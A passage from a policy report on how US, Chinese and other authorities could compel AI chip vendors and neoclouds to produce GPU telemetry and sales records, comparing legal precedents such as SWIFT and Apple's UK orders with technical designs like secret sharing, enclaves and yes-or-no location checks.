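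Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's technology in a similar way. Microsoft owns no part of it, and Bleu can support and bill its customers without Microsoft's help.

In December 2025, S3NS obtained SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's qualification for clouds that hold sensitive data. Bleu was still waiting for it in May 2026. SecNumCloud requires a provider to have its headquarters in the EU and caps non-EU shareholders' stakes at 24 percent individually and 39 percent collectively. AWS's subsidiary does not meet these requirements, regardless of how it arranges its staff.

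The European Commission uses a wider set of criteria. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 rates bidders for Commission contracts from level 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives. In a separate overall score, supply chains count for 20 percent and exposure to foreign law and jurisdiction for 10 percent. A cloud with European hardware and mediocre legal protection could score high overall, so a customer worried about confidentiality should look at the legal and operational results separately. According to Google, the Commission has chosen S3NS, as part of a consortium, for some of its sensitive needs.

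The French Sénat inquiry rejected Bleu as a lasting answer because its American supplier could cut off the technology. This mainly concerns continuity, but it also affects confidentiality, since a supplier that can stop updates can pressure the operator. The strength of that pressure depends on how long the cloud can run without updates. Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for 12 months if updates become a problem. Microsoft's technology director for France said the risk from missing updates would take several six-month periods to become serious. The deputies' rapporteur cited estimates that a security flaw stays unexploited for only 24 hours to five days (Assemblée nationale).

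These ventures give the strongest protection of the four against a US demand for billing records, because the company that issues the invoices has no US parent. Some foreign courts can still reach them, as the Ontario order against OVHcloud shows. GPU telemetry could also go to an American company if a French-owned neocloud had to run NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence to get chips.

### How SWIFT moved its records and the United States got them back

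SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, is the closest precedent for a private company that holds sensitive records on customers worldwide. Its messages include the sender, the recipient and the amount. In 2001 it kept copies of every message in two mirrored data centers, one in the Netherlands and the other in Virginia.

After the attacks of 11 September, the US Treasury sent administrative subpoenas to SWIFT's American operation and received large batches of messages. SWIFT negotiated limits that let the Treasury search the data only for terrorism investigations and let SWIFT's representatives watch the searches and stop them. European customers knew nothing about this until American newspapers revealed it in June 2006. In September 2006, Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken data protection law.

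SWIFT then built a new center in Switzerland. From the start of 2010, it stored messages between European banks at its Dutch and Swiss centers and no longer copied them to Virginia, so the Treasury could no longer easily get them. The Bank of Nova Scotia cases suggest the Treasury could have argued that SWIFT's US business gave American courts power over the European copies, but the United States negotiated with the EU instead.

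The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010. A second, which took effect that August, requires the US Treasury to copy each request it sends SWIFT to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request is necessary and as narrow as possible. Once Europol approves, SWIFT is legally bound to supply the data. The Treasury may search the data only where it has reason to suspect a link to terrorism, and must delete unextracted data within five years. The agreement excludes payments within the single euro payments area.

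The safeguard was weak at first. Europol had approved every request when its own data protection supervisors reported in 2011 that the written requests were too abstract for it to check properly and that the Treasury had supplied some of the supporting information orally.

After SWIFT moved data out of its Virginia center, the United States had to accept a treaty, an outside check and a right for Europeans to ask for corrections. The move worked because SWIFT was already a Belgian company and the Virginia center was the obvious way for the United States to reach the data. A California chipmaker that moved its records abroad would still have its headquarters within US reach. SWIFT also had two dozen governments willing to bargain for it, and the EU seems unlikely to do the same for a vendor's GPU readings.

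Even SWIFT could still be pressured over its market. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran and warned SWIFT that it could be a target, the company suspended several Iranian banks in November 2018, even though an EU blocking law forbade European companies to comply with those sanctions. SWIFT said it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

### Could a treaty make the records immune?

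International law puts some archives beyond the reach of any court or police force. A 1946 convention makes the United Nations' archives "inviolable wherever located", and the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassies' archives in similar terms. In the United States, a 1945 statute gives the same protection to the archives of international organizations that the president designates.

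Under a treaty signed in June 2017, Estonia keeps backup copies of essential state databases, such as its land and population registers, in a government data center in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian space without Estonia's permission, and the equipment and data are immune from search and seizure. People call this a "data embassy", but it is not a diplomatic mission, and the two states had to write the immunity into the treaty.

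A chipmaker can't sign such a treaty, because only states and international organizations can claim these immunities. Some states have considered offering private customers something similar. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that allows data stored in its data centers by foreign customers to remain subject to the law of the customer's home country. For a California vendor, that would limit Bahrain's power over its records and leave them subject to US law.

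Compute records would have real immunity only if an international organization held them and its members agreed to protect them. The host state would have to give up the right to search the premises. The United States and China would each have to recognize the archive as inviolable, since a treaty between Estonia and Luxembourg does not bind either of them. Governments would also have to protect staff from questioning, or officials could ask an employee for what they could not seize.

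In a case about the International Tin Council, which collapsed in the 1980s, Britain's highest court held that documents the council had deliberately given to outsiders no longer belonged to its protected archive. By the same logic, immunity for a central register would not cover the files a chipmaker or neocloud kept for itself, so vendors would have to delete their own copies.

The United States has little reason to accept this arrangement while it can get most of the records from American companies. It might accept if the organization also held records on Chinese-made chips, which it cannot now obtain. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a partial model, because governments give it confidential details of their nuclear facilities and receive its conclusions about one another. They took years to negotiate that system, and no comparable body exists for computing.

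### Keeping staff in one country away from records in another

A vendor can also change who can log in without changing its ownership or servers. For a US company worried about China, this is the cheapest effective measure. Once staff in Shanghai can no longer log in, Chinese officials have to approach the parent company in California, which can take legal advice and refuse without forcing an employee to choose between the company and the police.

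Barring local staff from records held abroad protects those records much less from the United States than from China when the vendor is based in California, because a subsidiary in Shanghai cannot reverse the parent company's decision. If the vendor barred its California staff from records in Dublin, its directors would still control the Dublin subsidiary and could quickly restore access.

Supervising foreign engineers protects records less well than removing their access. For years, Microsoft let engineers in China help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department, with American "digital escorts" entering the commands for them. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that many of the escorts lacked the skill to recognize malicious instructions. An escort who doesn't understand a command provides little security. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on those systems within days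 of the report, which did not establish that China had obtained any data through the arrangement.

Companies also tend to overlook indirect routes to the records. A support ticket may contain a customer's name and a table of serial numbers. A developer in Shanghai with no login to the database might still write code that runs on it, and could be told to add an export function. Someone who can reset a colleague's password can use that colleague's access. The vendor would have to remove identifying details from tickets and have staff outside China review and release the code and control accounts.

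A company should restrict access to records based on where employees work, not their citizenship, because location largely determines whom Chinese police can reach. US employment law also generally forbids discrimination by national origin. The main drawback is that someone outside China has to answer difficult questions during Asian working hours.

### Redrawing the example vendor

The example vendor could move its telemetry to Dublin and cancel every login in California and Shanghai. Either its own subsidiary or an independent Irish trustee with no US or Chinese business could then run the database. The table compares both options with the present arrangement.

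| State | Now | Dublin subsidiary | Dublin trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Engineers in California | The parent's power over its subsidiary | Pressure on the vendor, and any right it keeps to see the records |
| China | Engineers in Shanghai | Pressure on the parent's sales | Pressure on a parent that cannot open the records |
| Singapore | The neocloud, for its own machines | The same | The same |
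| Ireland | Pressure on the Dublin sales office | Staff in Dublin, for the whole database | Staff in Dublin, for the whole database |

Either change removes China's direct route, but canceling the Shanghai logins would have done that without moving anything. The move also gives Ireland power over people who can open every customer's readings. Other EU countries may gain some access too, because since August 2026 the EU's e-evidence regulation has let investigators in most member states send orders for electronic evidence directly to a covered provider in another member state.

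The subsidiary barely changes the vendor's position in a US court. The trustee could change it substantially, but only if the vendor actually gives up control of the records. Telemetry from Singapore would have to go directly to the trustee, and the vendor would receive only fault statistics and, when a machine failed, supervised access to that machine's readings. If the contract also let the vendor retrieve any customer's location history for a BIS audit, prosecutors would argue that the vendor had the practical ability to produce the data. BIS could require such a clause before granting the next export license.

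Neither arrangement covers the sales files, which the vendor needs in California to run its business and which US export rules require it to keep. The vendor can store the Beijing-owned tenant's name with the telemetry, which lets Irish officials match it to the machines, or with the sales files, which keeps it from the trustee and lets US prosecutors get it with an ordinary subpoena.

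## Which technical choices limit what a vendor can be forced to produce?

A vendor's software design can limit what a court order yields, even when the court has full power over the company. The vendor cannot hand over records it never collected, and files it cannot decrypt are of little use to whoever demands them. The table ranks five designs for a telemetry service like the example vendor's, starting with the strongest.

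| Design | What an order to the vendor still yields | What the vendor can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Leave telemetry with the customer and collect a yes-or-no answer | Dated answers | Where a missing chip went, or what it was doing |
| Collect less | Coarse locations, totals and recent readings | Brief events and old ones |
| Encrypt with the customer's key | Unreadable files, with their size, timing and sender | Faults across all customers, unless they share readings |
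| Split the key among custodians | One share, or the whole key if the state can reach enough custodians | Anything urgent, because several custodians must agree |
| Process data in sealed hardware | The results that the hardware releases | Anything the approved program does not look for |

None of these designs protects the readings a neocloud keeps for itself, or the vendor's sales files.

### A yes-or-no answer about location

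In an ordinary delay check, the landmark server learns which chip answered and roughly where it is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an alternative in which the chip contacts the landmarks, possibly without identifying itself, and works out its own location from the delays. The measurement stays on the device, and the chip signs a statement such as "this device is in an allowable area", which would normally be precise only to the country. The proposal is for specially secured hardware. Existing chips that can prove their identity could run a similar check, but it would be less trustworthy because their keys are easier to extract.

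Even one-word answers can reveal how many GPUs a neocloud has. If each of its 1,000 GPUs answers once a day, the vendor has 365,000 dated answers after a year, and anyone can find the size of the fleet by counting one day's answers. A single answer for the whole site would hide that number, although the vendor's sales records may show it anyway.

The main drawback of a yes-or-no design is that a "no", or no reply at all, gives investigators no information about where to look next. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using delay checks to find anomalies and following up with video or on-site inspections. This suits a yes-or-no design, because inspectors collect details only about chips that fail. The paper estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop, on top of the yearly cost of the landmark servers.

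Inspections alone are expensive. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that his team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, and that one organization keep a list of where every chip is supposed to be. The third party could keep timing data from the vendor. But the central list would be a new target, and the United States could easily demand it from an organization that depends on BIS for its certification.

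*Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch et al., 2026) presents a more private check that could prove a device was inside a region without revealing exactly where, and it lists GPU export controls as a possible use. The method is theoretical. It needs quantum communication to resist cheaters who work together in several places, and it protects privacy only if the verifiers follow the protocol. A version with ordinary signals works against a single cheater, but a smuggler could easily use two machines.

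### Coarser and shorter-lived records

A vendor that needs more than a yes-or-no answer can still round locations, keep only totals and delete readings early. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how precise a location check can be without the chipmaker's help. Using 168 public measurement points, they placed a rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center and rejected all 11 false locations they tried. They placed an older V100, which had fewer measurement points nearby, within 270 km.

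In most places, a vendor would lose little by recording only the country. But with an error of 44 km, it could not tell Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, just across a narrow strait. A vendor with customers in both would need closer landmarks or an occasional inspection.

Vendors can replace many usage logs with totals. The November 2026 remote-access rule depends on how many chips a Chinese-owned tenant can use at once, so a neocloud could record each tenant's daily maximum and discard its job logs. A court order would then reveal that the tenant had 800 H100s on 3 October, but not which jobs it ran. But the neocloud would also lose evidence it might need to show that a tenant qualified for the rule's exemption for recommender systems.

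Shorter retention limits how far back an order can reach. If the vendor kept readings for 30 days instead of 365, an investigator who arrived six months after a training run would find no readings from it.

### Checking what a chip is doing without its logs

Researchers have begun to check workloads by measuring the electricity a GPU draws. This requires no access to the customer's files, and readings from a sensor outside the chip are harder to fake than reports from the chip's own software.

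Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clipped a probe around the power supply of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not seen. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work, to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows containing prohibited training, even when he used five methods to disguise it. But the detector needs a complete sample of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the sample, it flagged 99.97 percent of declared idle time.

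These laboratory results are encouraging, but they cover only single GPUs, and a data center has thousands. The power traces are also very detailed compute records, since Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million measurements a second. An inspector who wanted to limit what a state could demand would have to analyze the traces on site, delete them and send away only the verdict, which would not identify the tenant.

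An operator can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that it ran a specified computation, without revealing private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but that most of the computing work goes into producing it. Only three of the 20 hardware accelerators it reviews for these proofs had been tested on machine learning, all on a relatively simple kind of neural network. Proving large training runs is probably not feasible for now.

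### Keys that only the customer holds

The neocloud could also encrypt its readings before sending them and never give the vendor the key. The vendor would then store a backup it could not read. If ordered to produce its records, the vendor would hand over the encrypted file, the neocloud's account name and network address, and the time and size of each upload. Upload sizes might still reveal roughly how many machines were running, unless the software made every upload the same size.

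The vendor would lose much of its reason for running the service, because it could no longer spot a fault that affected several customers. It also could not use the readings to catch a dishonest neocloud, because the neocloud could refuse to unlock them.

When a neocloud holds the encryption keys to its own records, a state that wants to read them has to approach the neocloud instead of the vendor. Singapore can order the neocloud to decrypt the records, and the United States can use its courts or export licenses to press it to do the same. Customer-held keys protect better against China, provided that the neocloud has no staff, owners or important customers there.

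### Splitting a key among several states

Secret sharing divides a key so that no single custodian can use it. The vendor would encrypt the telemetry, split the key and destroy the original. A small example shows how this works. Let the secret be 7 and the rule for making shares be

f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11,

where "modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Three custodians receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

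- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

Any two shares determine the line, and the secret is its value at x = 0. With the shares 10 and 2, the slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The shares 10 and 5 are two steps apart, so twice the slope is 5 − 10 = −5, which equals 6 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3 and the secret is 7, as before.

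One share reveals nothing about the secret, because a custodian that knows only f(1) = 10 can draw a line from that point to any secret from 0 to 10, and all of them fit equally well. A real key uses the same arithmetic with much larger numbers.

Splitting a key protects the records only if the custodians are independent, which companies under common ownership are not. Suppose the California parent holds the share 10, its Dublin subsidiary holds 2 and a Swiss trustee holds 5. A US court can order the parent to produce its own share and to tell the subsidiary to send its share. The court can then compute the key, 7, without approaching the trustee. In general, if k shares are enough to rebuild the key, any state that can coerce k custodians can read the records.

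An Irish trustee, a Swiss trustee and the Singapore neocloud would be a better choice if none of them had important business in the United States or China. Governments could still ask one another for help through treaties. The e-evidence regulation would make two trustees in the EU less independent than they looked.

The vendor could require all three shares, but the records would be lost if one custodian lost its share or refused to cooperate. Daily use also exposes the key. When support engineers combine shares to fix a machine, the rebuilt key exists on someone's computer, and a state can order that person to produce it.

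### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing processes data in an enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the software inside encrypts anything it writes to disk, with keys that exist only in the enclave's protected memory. An enclave could compare telemetry from many customers and report to the vendor only that a certain memory part was failing. An order to the vendor would yield that finding but not the telemetry behind it.

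Attestation, which Fleet Intelligence uses to check GPUs, can also confirm that an enclave is running the approved program before the customer sends any data. The processor signs a short code calculated from the program, but the code is meaningful only if outsiders can inspect the program's source, build it themselves and get the same code. *Double Blind Evals* warns that an enclave running a program nobody can inspect might copy the data out.

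Developers rarely make this possible. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 enclave deployments and could not reproduce 91 percent of them. Of the 115, 88 lacked published source code, a published reference version to compare it with, or both. The researchers reproduced ten of the other 27, three of them only after the developers supplied unpublished details. Most of the sample came from one list of open-source projects, so the percentage may not hold for commercial services, but it is still good evidence that customers should not treat the word "enclave" as a guarantee.

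Sealed hardware ranks last because the readings still reach the vendor's machines, and their secrecy depends on the processor's maker. Wilde and colleagues studied hardware from Intel and AMD, both American companies, so a customer worried about US government access would still rely on firms that US courts can reach. NVIDIA has extended the idea to GPUs, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that most components remain closed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies scale as the main obstacle to checking AI training this way, because the GPU systems it reviewed did not support jobs running on several GPUs. That limit matters little for telemetry, which an ordinary processor can analyze.

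### Britain's orders to Apple

The main objection to all five designs is that a state can order the vendor to change them. Britain has done this to Apple. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, the government can issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that compels a company "to make changes to their services" (Liberty 2026) so that the state can use its surveillance powers.

The dispute is over Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys to iCloud backups on users' devices. The first notice required Apple to remove such protection where "reasonably practicable", according to court documents described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain. Apple and the government agreed to end the company's first legal challenge.

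Britain later issued a second notice limited to UK users, and Apple challenged that one too, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*. On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal publicly confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. Martin (2026) reported in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the tribunal did not decide whether the notice was lawful and that a full hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

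The case shows that customer-held keys that defeat a warrant can still fail against an order to change the product. Such an order can also be hard to hide, because millions of British users could see that the feature was gone, long before the government admitted to anything. A change that made one chip vendor's software collect an extra field from one customer would be much less noticeable.

### Could the United States or China order a change?

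No US statute clearly lets a court make a vendor redesign its telemetry software. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to create new records. In 2016 a judge in California used the All Writs Act, a general law from 1789, to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. A judge in New York refused a similar request. The FBI dropped the California case after it found another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on the order.

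In a 2003 case closer to telemetry, the FBI wanted a company to turn its in-car emergency system into a listening device. A federal appeals court ruled against the FBI, mainly because this would have disabled the emergency service for the customer. Adding a field to telemetry would not disrupt a vendor's service, so the vendor could not rely on that reasoning. US investigators can also get court orders requiring communications providers to help record network addresses as they are used. If the dashboard counts as a communications service, such an order might reveal where a machine connects from, even if the vendor normally deletes its addresses.

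Export controls are a more likely route, because BIS could refuse a license unless the vendor collected more data. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, notes that the bill's text is not to be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. That provision protects the chip's operation but does not limit how much location data BIS could ask for.

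Chinese law gives officials a broader basis for demanding technical help. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give police and state security agencies "technical support", and the Counterterrorism Law of 2015 requires telecommunications and internet companies to provide technical interfaces and help with decryption in terrorism cases. It is unclear whether either law lets officials order a rewrite of a foreign vendor's telemetry software, and there appears to be no public example. Even without clear legal authority, officials could pressure a developer in Shanghai, so the staff outside China who review the code should also hold the keys that sign each release.

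### What customers can check for themselves

Customers who run an open-source agent such as NVIDIA's still cannot see what the vendor does with their readings. The published code also does not prove that the program on a customer's server was built from it.

Published builds can close that second gap, as they do for enclaves, because a customer or a security researcher can rebuild the program and compare the result. If the vendor also publishes an identifying code for every release, a customer can tell whether it has received a different version from everyone else. A state could still order the vendor to add a field for all customers, but the change would be public. Customers also can't use published builds of the agent to check closed software inside the chip.

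If customers control the updates, the vendor cannot install an altered version on its own. Customers can delay an update, read the changes and refuse it. This works best when they lose little by refusing. A neocloud that needs the newest version to keep its warranty, fix a security flaw or qualify for more chips will probably install it.

Together, these measures make secret changes difficult but still allow open ones. They help protect against an order that a state wants to hide, such as a Chinese demand to watch one customer, but do little against a US rule that applies to every exporter.

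### Deleting records that the law requires a vendor to keep

A vendor can't always delete data early, because the US requires it to keep export records for five years, Vietnam requires it to keep some user data for 24 months, and investigators or Congress may demand that it preserve data.

Avellar and Grunewald note that the general US recordkeeping rule does not require companies to keep inventory logs of their chips. Data centers approved under one special BIS program must keep these logs and report twice a year. A vendor can therefore usually delete old temperature and utilization readings, unless it has used them to investigate a diversion or has reason to expect a demand for them.

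Choosing not to collect data could be seen as "self-blinding", which BIS forbids. An exporter self-blinds if, for example, it tells sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will use the chips for. A vendor that has never received detailed telemetry can argue that it has not blinded itself. That argument is weaker for a vendor that already receives the data and stops collecting it, especially if one of its customers looks suspicious. Its case would be stronger if it made the change for all customers at once, wrote down the security reasons and replaced the lost data with another check on diversion.

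The software also needs a way to suspend deletion for one customer. Without it, a preservation demand about a single neocloud could force the vendor to keep every customer's readings.

### A new telemetry flow for the example vendor

The example vendor could combine several of these designs for its Singapore customer:

1. The agent on each server writes detailed readings to a database in the neocloud's own data center. The neocloud holds the only key and deletes the readings after 30 days.
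2. An independent company outside the United States and China times a reply from each chip once a day. It tells the vendor whether all of the site's chips passed and gives serial numbers only for those that did not. It deletes the timings after a week.
3. The neocloud records the daily peak capacity of each Chinese-owned tenant for its own BIS file. It gives the vendor a signed statement that it either has a license or does not need one, and the vendor asks for details if anything looks wrong.
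4. When a machine fails, the neocloud sends that machine's last 24 hours of readings, without customer names, to support staff outside China. The vendor deletes them when the repair is finished.
5. The neocloud installs updates itself, after comparing each one with the published build.

The independent company can perform its role using today's delay checks. If future chips could work out their own location, the company would no longer need to record any timings.

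A US order to the vendor would then yield the daily answers, any open repair files and the sales records, but not the activity history that might reveal the Beijing-owned tenant's training runs. Staff in Shanghai could not open any of the telemetry. Singapore could still get everything from the neocloud, and BIS could ask for the same data when the neocloud next applied for a license.

The new flow would not cover readings the vendor already has. If US prosecutors have subpoenaed the Singapore telemetry, the vendor must keep the relevant part of its old database until it has answered the subpoena and its lawyers confirm that its duty to preserve the data has ended.
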